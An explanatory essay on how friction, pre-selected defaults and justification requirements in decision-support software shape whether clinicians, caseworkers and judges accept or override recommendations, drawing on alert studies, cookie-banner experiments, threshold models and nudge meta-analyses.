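# Interface friction, defaults and override-justification requirements in decision support

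## What a decision-support tool asks of its user

Decision-support software gives advice to a person who then makes a decision. Hospitals use it to check prescriptions and suggest treatments. Government offices, courts, insurers and armed forces use it to sort cases, score risks and pick out targets. How people respond depends partly on how good the advice is and partly on how much work the software requires for each possible answer. An extra click, a box already ticked or a form to fill in can be enough to make agreeing quick and refusing slow, or the reverse.

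In an invented case, a family doctor opens the record of a patient whose blood pressure has been high for months, and a panel appears that reads "Start lisinopril, 10 mg daily." Below it are two buttons. "Accept" sends the prescription to the pharmacy. "Reject" opens a form with a list of reasons, a required text box, and a warning that the practice's medical director can read the entry.

The line about lisinopril is the *recommendation*, meaning whatever the tool proposes or advises. Acting on it is *acceptance* and acting against it is an *override*. The form adds *friction*, which is any time, effort, delay or exposure that an interface attaches to a choice. Exposure counts because a doctor may mind the medical director reading the entry much more than spending half a minute typing it. The form also imposes a *justification requirement*, since the doctor must record a reason before the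 choice goes through. The reason is an *accountable justification* because other people can read it, whereas typing it in a private text box would take the same effort without the exposure.

The *default* is the outcome that takes effect if the user changes nothing or does nothing, and this screen has two. The patient gets 10 mg if the doctor clicks "accept" without changing the dose, and no prescription if she closes the record without clicking either button. A programmer could easily reverse the second default so that the prescription went out at the end of the day unless somebody stopped it, which would greatly change the function of the same two buttons.

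Suppose a doctor needs two seconds to accept a tool's recommendation and forty to reject it. The *friction gap* is the friction of overriding minus the friction of accepting. Here it is 38 seconds plus however much the doctor minds the exposure that comes with overriding. The gap is smaller for someone who pastes a stock phrase into the justification box than for someone who writes a new sentence each time.

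Real forms look much like the invented one. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. A doctor who overrides it picks a reason from a list, such as "will discuss with patient" or "will review chart", and can add a comment. The doctor can also choose to see the alert again at the next visit, which suggests that two buttons are too few. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a simulated test bed for psychologists' diagnostic software, treats accepting, overriding and deferring as the three possible responses to a recommendation. But overriding and deferring can be hard to tell apart. A doctor who picks "will review chart" has not yet refused the recommendation, but the blood-pressure study counts that answer as an override.

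### Who proposes and who objects

In the invented case, the machine makes a recommendation and the person decides whether to follow it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this the "AI-as-advisor" approach and describes it as the dominant way of pairing predictive AI with human experts. The paper also identifies a weakness in the approach, which is that the person decides after seeing the output and so must distinguish accurate advice from inaccurate advice.

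Much medical software responds to a decision its user has already proposed. When a doctor orders a drug, for example, a warning appears if the patient already takes something that interacts with it. Computer scientists of the 1980s and 1990s called programs of this kind critiquing systems. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes them as reviewing the user's proposed decision or course of action, pointing out risks and suggesting alternatives. Hagglund's examples include HELP, an early hospital system that raised an alert whenever it detected a reason against a treatment.

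Irandoust (2006) explains in *Critiquing systems for decision support* that an expert system takes in a description of the problem and produces a solution. Its users have to accept or reject an answer they had no part in working out and may not fully understand. A critiquing system also takes in the user's own solution and produces comments on it. Some critiquing systems compute their own answer and report where the user's differs. Others only check the user's solution against a set of rules and may have no alternative to offer.

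"Override" therefore names two different acts. A user who overrides a proposal turns down an answer that came from outside and usually finds another, while a user who overrides a warning carries on with a plan they had already made. The stock reasons for overriding differ in the same way. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), a study of drug-allergy warnings, lists "Interaction noted, will take precautions" and "Essential therapy, will take precautions" among the reasons clinicians pick, both of which defend a decision already made. The reasons in the blood-pressure alert mostly put off a decision that somebody else has suggested.

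Heeding a warning can also take more effort than overriding it. A doctor who heeds a drug warning may have to cancel the order, think of a substitute and enter it, whereas overriding may take a single click. In Khan and Schnipper's (2026) *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician complained that users who agreed an alert had found a problem still had to return to the previous screen and fix it themselves. So even a warning that requires a written reason for every override can take no more effort to override than to heed, or even less.

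The same override rate also reflects quite different behaviour for proposals and for warnings. A tool that makes a proposal in every case will often propose what the user would have done anyway, and its acceptance rate includes those cases. A drug warning appears only after the user has chosen something the software flags, so heeding it generally means changing that choice.

The difference between tools that warn and tools that propose matters because much of the evidence on friction comes from medical warnings. Findings about how long a form takes, or whether people type nonsense into it, probably carry over to tools that make proposals. It is much less certain that a form which makes doctors reconsider their own orders would also make caseworkers go along with a machine's verdict. The screen's appearance doesn't determine which kind of tool it is, because an alert can pop up like a warning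 and still propose a treatment that the doctor had not thought of ordering.

### Passive alerts, soft stops and hard stops

Designers classify alerts by how much they interfere with the user's work. A *passive alert*, such as a coloured flag beside a test result, does not interrupt the user. A *soft stop* interrupts, but the user can override it alone, sometimes after giving a reason. A *hard stop* blocks an action outright or until a third party permits it. Hospitals grade their alerts this way partly to limit *alert fatigue*, the decline in users' attention after many irrelevant alerts.

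Usage is inconsistent enough that Powers, Shiffman, Melnick and colleagues (2018) set out to standardise it in *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*. The definition of a hard stop given above is essentially theirs, as quoted in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Their definition of a soft stop is a little narrower because it always requires the user to enter a reason, while Cenacchi and colleagues also count a click to confirm.

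Other papers define these terms differently. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (2021), a soft stop is an alert that the prescriber can close without deciding anything, and a hard stop is one that the prescriber must answer before moving on. An alert that requires a typed reason is therefore a hard stop by this definition, though Powers and colleagues would call it soft. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* (2024) calls alerts that need an acknowledgement "passive", although they would be soft stops under other definitions. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (2018) allows users to override a hard stop after taking a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist. Anyone comparing trials of hard stops therefore has to check what each alert prevented users from doing.

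*Rationale, design, and implementation protocol* (2011), the plan for a trial of a decision tool in primary care, classifies alerts by whether they interrupt the user and whether they require the user to either comply or explain. Requiring an explanation adds work only for users who decline.

### Four ways to distribute the effort

Friction can sit on refusal, on acceptance, on both or on neither, and all four arrangements exist.

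AI writing assistants make it more work to reject some suggestions than to accept them all, even without a form to fill in. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes how commercial assistants typically return a long list of edits followed by a single prompt to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, but a user who wants only the good edits has to evaluate and act on each one. Refusing the whole list is presumably easy too. Other tools add work through a form, such as a UK Home Office immigration tool that requires officials to explain why they rejected its recommendation.

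The clearest example of the reverse arrangement is a rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, not yet in effect, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Exceptions are allowed in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

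Tao and colleagues also mention university instructors in Australia who make students keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words justifying each decision to adopt or reject an AI output. Code completion, at the other extreme, requires only a keypress. GitHub's *Keyboard shortcuts* lists Tab for accepting a suggestion from its Copilot assistant in the editor Visual Studio Code, and Esc for dismissing it.

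| Where the friction sits | Type of system | To accept | To override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on refusal | AI writing assistant with an "apply all" question | One click | A separate action for each edit, if the user wants only some |
| Only on acceptance | Remote biometric identification under the EU's AI Act | Two people separately confirm the match | No second confirmation |
| On both | Coursework decision log | 50 to 75 words | 50 to 75 words |
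| On neither | Code completion | Tab key | Esc key |

The decision log and the code editor both have an effort gap of roughly zero, but the log slows the student down whatever the answer is, while the editor slows nobody down. A description of an interface therefore needs the total friction as well as the gap. The table covers only the effort that the interface adds. It leaves out the thought needed to read a suggested block of code properly, whichever key the programmer presses afterwards.

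### Why designers add friction, and what critics fear

Users of decision-support tools can make two opposite errors. One is *automation bias*, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A doctor makes this error if she accepts lisinopril because the screen recommended it, even though the patient's chart records a bad reaction to the drug.

*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An example is a doctor who dismisses sound dosing advice because it came from a computer.

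Both definitions depend on whether the recommendations are accurate, so neither error can be identified from an acceptance rate alone. If a doctor accepts 95 of 100 recommendations and 20 of the 100 were wrong, the doctor accepted at least 15 wrong ones. If all 100 were right, the same doctor rejected five good ones. Making recommendations harder to reject appears to fix the problem in the second case but makes it worse in the first.

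Designers mostly have in mind users who reject advice carelessly. A member of a hospital committee that approves new alerts told Khan and Schnipper that colleagues favoured interrupting clinicians because they were very worried that someone would otherwise miss something. The same person mentioned the risk of a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, so the people who add an alert may be thinking about inspections as well as patients.

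The tool also stores overrides, and any reasons given for them, in an *override log*, which an organisation can use later to show who departed from a recommendation and why. If users don't have to give a reason for accepting a recommendation, the log contains no record of why they accepted it.

A more appealing motive is to learn from the disagreement. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy, Ray and colleagues (2019) examined clinicians' free-text reasons for overriding alerts to find alerts that had malfunctioned. A doctor who types that the patient stopped taking the drug last year has, in effect, reported a bug. To get candid reports, a designer should make the comment box quick to fill in and let clinicians be rude without repercussions. This can conflict with the aim of deterring overrides, which gives the designer some reason to make commenting slower and less safe.

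Critics fear that a person will approve whatever the machine produces without reviewing it, while the organisation still describes the decision as human. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, but an official can have that power without using it. British data-protection law has special rules for decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, says that the involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the regulator that it feared a "massive loophole" for cases in which a person acts solely on the machine's conclusion. A click on "accept" doesn't show whether that has happened, because a doctor who spent ten minutes with the chart and a doctor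 who never opened it would click the same button.

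## How the cost of saying no changes the decision

Suppose the doctor has read the chart and suspects that the lisinopril recommendation is wrong. Whether she rejects it depends on how strong her suspicion is, how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject it, and how much work rejecting it takes. A few lines of algebra show how these factors trade off, and why half a minute of paperwork can lead her to accept a recommendation she seriously doubts.

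### The threshold for refusing

Let *p* be the probability, in the doctor's own judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and *R* the loss from rejecting a right one. Accepting then has an expected loss of *pA*, and rejecting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*. With nothing else at stake, she should reject when *pA* is larger than (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

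*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a right one, the user should reject a recommendation whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If accepting a wrong one is nine times worse, the user should reject it whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 10%.

Most of these losses fall on the patient, though. Let *s* be the share that the doctor personally feels, whether through conscience, blame or the work of putting things right. The friction falls entirely on her. Let *D* be the friction gap converted into the same units as the losses, which makes it a *cost gap*. She now expects to feel *spA* if she accepts and *s*(1 − *p*)*R* + *D* if she rejects, so she rejects only if

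*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*) + *D* / (*s*(*A* + *R*))

If *A* = *R* = 100 and *s* = 0.1, friction adds *D*/20 to the threshold. The threshold is 0.5 with no cost gap and 0.7 with a cost gap of 4. With a cost gap of 10 it reaches 1.0, so anyone less than certain that accepting is wrong will accept, even though 10 is only a tenth of the harm from one wrong acceptance.

| Cost gap (*D*) | Threshold if the user feels a tenth of the losses | If the user feels half | If the user feels all |
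|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A little friction matters so much in the column for a tenth because users weigh it against only the part of the loss that they feel. A user who is certain that a recommendation is wrong expects to feel a loss of *sA* from accepting it, which is 10 here, so a form with a friction of 10 cancels the whole reason to refuse. Friction therefore has the most effect where the consequences fall on somebody else, such as a benefits claimant whom the caseworker will never meet, or where the stakes are low for everyone.

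Users give up their least confident refusals first. With the threshold at 0.7, a doctor who is 95% sure that the recommendation is wrong still rejects it, while a doctor who is 60% sure accepts it. Of ten refusals made at 60% confidence, on average six would be correct and four would be mistakes, so deterring all ten causes 600 in harm and prevents 400. If users judge the probabilities accurately, a positive cost gap can only make their decisions worse.

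Users may misjudge how likely the tool is to be wrong. A doctor with strong algorithm aversion might feel 60% sure that the tool is wrong in situations where it is wrong only 30% of the time. If each wrong decision causes 100 units of harm, deterring ten of those refusals would prevent 700 units of harm and cause 300. The case for friction therefore depends on users being too suspicious of the tool. Even then, friction filters refusals by how sure the user feels, so it doesn't stop users who are confident but mistaken.

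The same formula applies to tools that make it harder to accept a recommendation. A cost gap of −4 lowers the threshold to 0.3, so the user refuses some recommendations that are probably right.

### What goes into the cost gap

Lost time is the easiest burden to measure, and it is often tiny. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which interruptive alerts at one large academic health system appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each. Users also have to guess how much time they will lose, and can guess badly. According to *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians who postponed an alert about helping patients stop smoking saved no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert came back.

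The mental effort of refusing a proposal varies from case to case. The user usually has to think of an alternative and, if a reason is required, put a suspicion into words. A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill, but can't say exactly why, will find the text box harder to fill in than a nurse who can point to an abnormal blood test. The form therefore makes refusals based on experience harder than refusals based on a measurement, although either nurse may be right.

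Having to write a justification that others can read can deter people even when it takes seconds to write. In one trial, requiring prescribers to justify antibiotics in the patient's record reduced unnecessary prescribing.

How much a delay matters depends on who is waiting. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* reports prescribers' observed responses to 119 alerts at an English hospital. They overrode alerts about blood-clot risk more often during ward rounds than at other times. The sample is small and the study does not isolate the cause, but a doctor whose team is waiting at the bedside presumably has more reason to choose the quickest option.

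When staff have quotas, the extra time it takes to override a tool can count against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes, among its principles for human oversight, that overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". For example, a caseworker might have 420 working minutes and a target of 65 cases. She needs six minutes to read a case and accept the tool's recommendation, but ten to refuse it, because she has to fill in a form. Accepting every recommendation would take 390 minutes and leave 30 spare, so she can refuse at most seven and still meet her target.

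Now suppose the tool is wrong in ten cases and she spots all ten. Refusing them all would bring her shift's work to 430 minutes, so she would have to stay late, miss the target, or let three bad recommendations through. The first seven refusals each use up four minutes of slack, but with the eighth, unless she stays late, she misses the target and faces whatever her manager does to people who miss it. The cost gap jumps mid-shift even though the screen hasn't changed. A manager could also change the gap without touching the software by setting a target of 60 cases, which would leave her an hour to spare, enough for 15 refusals. A caseworker who can't tell in the morning how many bad recommendations are coming may start rationing her refusals well before the seventh.

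### The same shift in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory gives psychologists a more general way to describe how the extra effort of saying no affects decisions. It separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer or the other.

Suppose each recommendation arouses some level of suspicion in the user. Wrong recommendations tend to arouse more than right ones, but some wrong ones arouse less suspicion than some right ones. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the user's *sensitivity*, or *d*′. A user with a *d*′ of zero can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the user starts to reject recommendations.

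If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, a stricter criterion for rejection reduces both. Getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires greater sensitivity, for example from better evidence about the case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that, in the standard theory, the best criterion depends on the benefits and drawbacks of each outcome. The extra effort of rejecting a recommendation rather than accepting it is one more drawback. A form that adds work but no information changes the criterion but not sensitivity. A form that makes the user look at the chart again might improve sensitivity too, which is the hope behind many requirements to give a reason.

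Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and the user knows this error rate and has a *d*′ of 2. The bell curves have equal widths, and the losses are the same as before. At a threshold of 0.5, the user rejects about 124 of the wrong recommendations and 36 of the right ones. A cost gap of 4 raises the threshold to 0.7, and the user then rejects about 91 wrong recommendations and 14 right ones. Friction has prevented 22 mistaken rejections but also 33 correct ones, so total mistakes rise from 112 to 123. At a cost gap of 10, the user makes 200 mistakes by accepting every wrong recommendation.

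Overall accuracy barely changes between the first two cases, from 88.8% to 87.7%, but the mix of mistakes changes a lot. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different cause. The study compared tools that recommend an answer with tools organised around hypotheses. Participants were about equally accurate overall with both, but they required less evidence before confirming a suspect when they used the recommending tools. A trial that reports only accuracy could miss such a change.

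In the signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral attitude towards the AI's advice works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A general lean towards accepting helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when the person is. Even when the tool is good, adding friction to refusals helps only users who underrate it, because those who know its record will already lean towards accepting.

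Readers comparing these papers should check the sign of the criterion. A negative value means a tendency to accept in *Beyond AI advice* but a tendency to reject in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is about language models that check recommendations.

### When departing from advice feels like a loss

People can be more reluctant to reject a recommendation than to accept it even when the interface makes both equally easy. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person for whom the recommendation changes how bad a mistake feels.

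One of their examples is a judge who must decide whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. The judge knows things that the algorithm doesn't, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and the algorithm draws on a large database of past cases. A recommendation to jail can change the judge's decision in two ways. The judge may learn something about the risk from it, which is the tool's purpose. The judge may also become more afraid to release the defendant, even if their estimate of the risk stays the same.

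McLaughlin and Spiess model the fear as an extra loss that the judge suffers only when they override the tool and are wrong. Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant and releasing one who then offends each carry a loss of 100. Without the extra loss, the judge releases defendants whose chance of offending is at most one half. If releasing against a jail recommendation adds another 100 when the defendant offends, the cut-off falls to 100 / (100 + 100 + 100), or one third. The recommendation therefore leads the judge to jail defendants whose risk, by the judge's own estimate, is between a third and a half and who would otherwise be released.

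Institutions are one source of the extra loss. A doctor whose patient comes to harm may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the screening software also recommended the candidate. These pressures are uneven, because releasing someone who then offends draws attention, whereas nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The extra loss can also arise without institutions. According to prospect theory, an account of choice in behavioural economics, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses from it more strongly than gains. If the recommended action sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, the cut-off is again one third.

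McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat cost for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not the departure is right, and get the threshold formula derived above with *s* = 1. They find this less realistic for judges and doctors, because it implies that people will sometimes follow advice they know to be wrong, but they note that it fits a cost that a designer imposes regardless of the outcome. A compulsory form is such a cost. For a user who feels a tenth of the losses, a flat cost of 10 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0. A penalty of 10 that applies only when the refusal proves mistaken raises it to 0.67, and a user who is certain that the recommendation is wrong still refuses. If an organisation must discourage refusals, reviewing the ones that went badly should therefore suppress fewer well-founded objections than requiring a form for every refusal, at least if users trust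 the reviewers to judge correctly.

The extra loss makes people follow recommendations more and use their own knowledge less. In some versions of the model, decisions end up worse than they would be with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that the tool should sometimes make no recommendation. In one example, the algorithm's evidence is a number distributed evenly between 0 and 1, where higher means more dangerous. For judges who feel no extra loss, the best three-message tool recommends release in the bottom third and jail in the top third, and is neutral in between. If judges feel an extra loss when they release someone against a jail recommendation, both cut-offs should move up so that the tool recommends jail less often.

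The neutral message gives judges a rough idea of the risk while leaving them free to act on what they know. A tool that shows risk scores can do something similar by hiding the middling ones. This removes information, which would make decisions worse if judges felt no extra loss, but it can improve decisions if judges were following the scores out of fear. Judges must also read a blank as neutral, because if they took it to mean "probably dangerous", it would act as a recommendation. The argument is mathematical, is not backed by a trial of the remedy, and assumes that judges and designers agree about how bad each mistake is. Where they disagree, McLaughlin and Spiess accept that extra adherence might serve the designer's aims.

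### What one extra click does

Websites use pop-ups called cookie banners to ask permission to track visitors. Researchers can measure friction more cleanly in these banners than in most decision-support tools, because they can add one click to "reject" without changing the rest of the request. The banners don't give advice, but visitors face a similar choice between going along and taking the trouble to refuse.

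Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, showed consent pop-ups to 40 people in the United States during their ordinary browsing. Moving "reject all" off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and the researchers thought this would make them better than average at handling these interfaces. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that removing the opt-out from the first page raises acceptance by 20 to 30 points.

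A larger experiment found a smaller rise in acceptance. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, gave 563 American users a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie banner from site to site and, where possible, passed each choice on to the real website. On sites the researchers assigned, participants rejected cookies in 24% of responses to a neutral banner, and hiding "reject" behind a settings menu cut this rate by 17.8 points. In participants' own browsing, the rejection rate fell by 9.4 points from 14%. The extra click removed about three quarters of refusals on assigned sites and two thirds in participants' own browsing. Acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 points respectively, because some people closed the banner or chose particular cookies instead. Studies of friction in decision-support tools should likewise count the refusals it deters separately from the acceptances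 it produces.

Hiding "accept" had the opposite effect, lowering acceptance by 46 points on the assigned sites and 43 in ordinary browsing. Reordering or recolouring the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4 points.

Going through the settings menu took about four extra seconds, which is worth four cents at the average American wage Farronato and colleagues use, $36 an hour. Yet in the model they fitted to people's choices, even the group keenest to accept cookies disliked the click about as much as it liked accepting them. Either people care very little about cookies, or an unfamiliar menu bothers them much more than the lost seconds do. The researchers convert their results into dollars by assuming that the unpleasantness is proportional to time, so the dollar figures can't show which explanation is right.

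Under the formula, friction has the most effect when stakes are low, as they are with cookie banners. A 20-point effect on cookie choices gives no reason to expect the same effect on a doctor who fears that a dose will kill someone. It is a better guide to how users respond to the hundredth routine recommendation of a shift, when their doubts are mild and the consequences fall on someone else.

### Habit, inattention and duty

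Sometimes users consider neither their doubts nor the effort of saying no, although the formula assumes they weigh one against the other. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) showed each of 228 people in Britain eight banners and found that 93.8% of the answers were "agree". Agreeing brought no stated benefit, and hiding the refusal behind another click had no clear effect. Only 4% of participants changed their answer from one banner to another. So few answers were refusals that the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of the added effort, but the researchers suspected that years of banners had trained people to agree.

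The researchers then reversed the designs for another 255 people, making it harder to agree than to refuse. Agreement fell to 53.2%, and hiding "agree" multiplied the odds of refusing by about 2.5. Participants also misremembered 15.3% of their choices, compared with 2.6% in the original experiment. Some had probably clicked where the "agree" button usually is, so a designer who saw only the change in refusals might mistake those clicks for a change of mind about privacy.

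The threshold doesn't apply to users who never consider a recommendation, because they have no *p* to compare with it. *Senseful Consense* (2026) describes a study in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the cookie banner, while 25.4% accepted everything and 5.3% rejected everything. In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, people closed the neutral banner without choosing 8% of the time on assigned sites and 22% of the time when browsing for themselves. Making refusal easier does little for people who don't consider the recommendation, and what happens to them depends on the default.

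Professional duty is harder to study with cookie banners, because people have no such duty when they respond to one. The nearest case is one participant in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment who rejected every request, however many clicks it took. The formula could represent that person with a very large *A*, or a conscientious doctor with an *s* close to 1, but it would still imply that the doctor would agree if refusing took enough effort. A doctor who believes that a prescription is dangerous may be unwilling to agree however much effort refusing takes, and if the form becomes unbearable she might telephone the pharmacist instead. The override log would then show one fewer refusal, although she had not accepted the recommendation.

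## Pre-selected answers and silence that counts as consent

A default determines the outcome for people who never make a choice, such as the visitors who ignored their cookie banners. It also influences people who do choose. If the dose box in the lisinopril panel is already filled in with 10 mg, some doctors who would have typed 5 mg into an empty box will leave it at 10 mg.

### Why people leave defaults alone

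Psychologists have proposed three causes of default effects, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call ease, endorsement and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Ease is the effort a person saves by not changing the answer. Endorsement is the advice people read into a default because they assume that whoever filled in the box had a reason. Endowment means the default becomes the person's reference point, so moving from a default of 10 mg to 5 mg feels like a loss.

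A designer who wants to weaken a default needs to know which cause is responsible. Adding a 5 mg button would help if doctors accept 10 mg to save effort. If they read it as advice, a note explaining that the software fills in 10 mg for everybody might do more. Neither change would necessarily stop doctors from using 10 mg as a reference point, so the designer might have to leave the box empty.

Researchers can separate the causes by varying one and holding the others constant. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. This points to endorsement, since distrust doesn't make a box harder to untick. In another experiment, arbitrarily labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive. The cookie-banner experiments point to effort, since an extra click mattered far more than the buttons' order or colour.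 *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which pools studies that added or removed many kinds of friction, likewise found the largest effects from changes to effort.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also tried to compare the three causes across existing research on defaults. Two trained coders read each study and rated how strongly its design would trigger each cause. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, but the score for ease made no difference. This is weak evidence against effort as a cause, because the coders were guessing at what participants felt and few of the studies made the default hard to change. Outside the laboratory, the difficulty of changing a default can vary widely. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

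A recommendation in decision support already endorses an option, so pre-selecting that option may add little further advice. A default that nobody meant as advice is more worrying. For example, a doctor may mistake a default of "30 tablets" for a clinical judgement when it is only the number somebody entered while setting up the software.

### How large the effect is

Researchers usually express these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 results covering 73,675 people and found an average *d* of 0.68. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were significant in the expected direction, ten were not significant and two were significant in the opposite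 direction.

The 27 points are the difference between opt-out and opt-in defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with screens that force everyone to choose, so a designer who pre-ticks an answer on a screen that used to require a choice should probably expect a smaller change.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, covered a much wider range of "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. An early text of their paper gives an average effect of 0.45 for all nudges and 0.62 for defaults, and the later version gives 0.43 overall. They found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. In the early text, they calculated that severe bias would reduce the overall effect to 0.03, but they thought the evidence only partly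 supported bias that severe.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed the data by averaging several statistical models of how unsuccessful studies might go unpublished, and the overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for structure nudges rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. They did not report a corrected figure for defaults alone.

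In their own paper, Jachimowicz and colleagues corrected the defaults studies for missing results, and the average effect rose to 0.80 instead of falling. Their method suggested that the missing studies had large effects, although they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected averages assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero implies that about as many nudges backfire as work, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Both can be true only if researchers left a great many failures unpublished. The same pattern would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired, and we can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. Replication Index calculates that even in Maier and colleagues'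 model, the nudges that push in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses that had the same problem. Its average effect of 0.27 held up under one kind of correction but fell almost to zero under another. The article also cites a comparison in which trials run by two government nudge units changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for trials published in academic journals.

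A hospital can't use any of these averages to predict what will happen if it changes the number in a dose box. Jachimowicz and colleagues' results vary so much that even a correct average would poorly predict the next study's result. The blog Data Colada criticises the whole practice of averaging such different studies. A hospital would do better to look at what happened when other hospitals changed a similar box.

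### Changing only the default in a health record

Many experiments change a default along with something else, such as adding a requirement to give a reason in Paul Goodwin's forecasting experiment, but a few health systems have changed little besides the default.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, ran a randomised trial at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx. Half of the sites set the default quantity for new opioid prescriptions to 10 tablets. The others kept their existing default, typically 30 or blank. Prescribers could change the number freely. Across 21,331 patients, the new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and cut the average prescription by about two tablets.

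The shift was larger when the University of Pennsylvania's health system set the default supply of statins, which lower cholesterol, to 90 days. Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, report that the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. They estimated the increase at 20.3 percentage points after comparing statins with a thyroid drug whose default stayed the same, though they did not randomise the change.

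The contrast is larger when measured as a share of the prescriptions each default could have changed. Before the statin change, 29.3% of prescriptions were for something other than 90 days, and the new default shifted about 70% of those. At the Bronx sites that switched to 10 tablets, 61.7% of earlier prescriptions had been for more than 10, and the default shifted only about an eighth of those. One likely reason is that the Bronx prescribers were already choosing for themselves, since their median prescription was 15 tablets when the quantity box was typically prefilled with 30 or blank. Doctors probably also care more about how many opioid tablets a patient takes home than about how often a patient collects a statin, and the threshold formula predicts a smaller effect where people care more.

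It is harder to tell whether the Bronx default prevented mostly bad prescriptions or mostly good ones. Overall, patients were no more likely to need another opioid prescription within 30 days or to visit an emergency department. In an exploratory analysis, however, repeat prescriptions and emergency visits rose among patients on the more tightly controlled opioids, relative to patients on other opioids. Ten tablets may have been too few for some of them. More reassuringly, doctors in the statin study still chose a 30-day supply in about 8% of cases, and they later changed the drug or its strength about as often as before the default changed.

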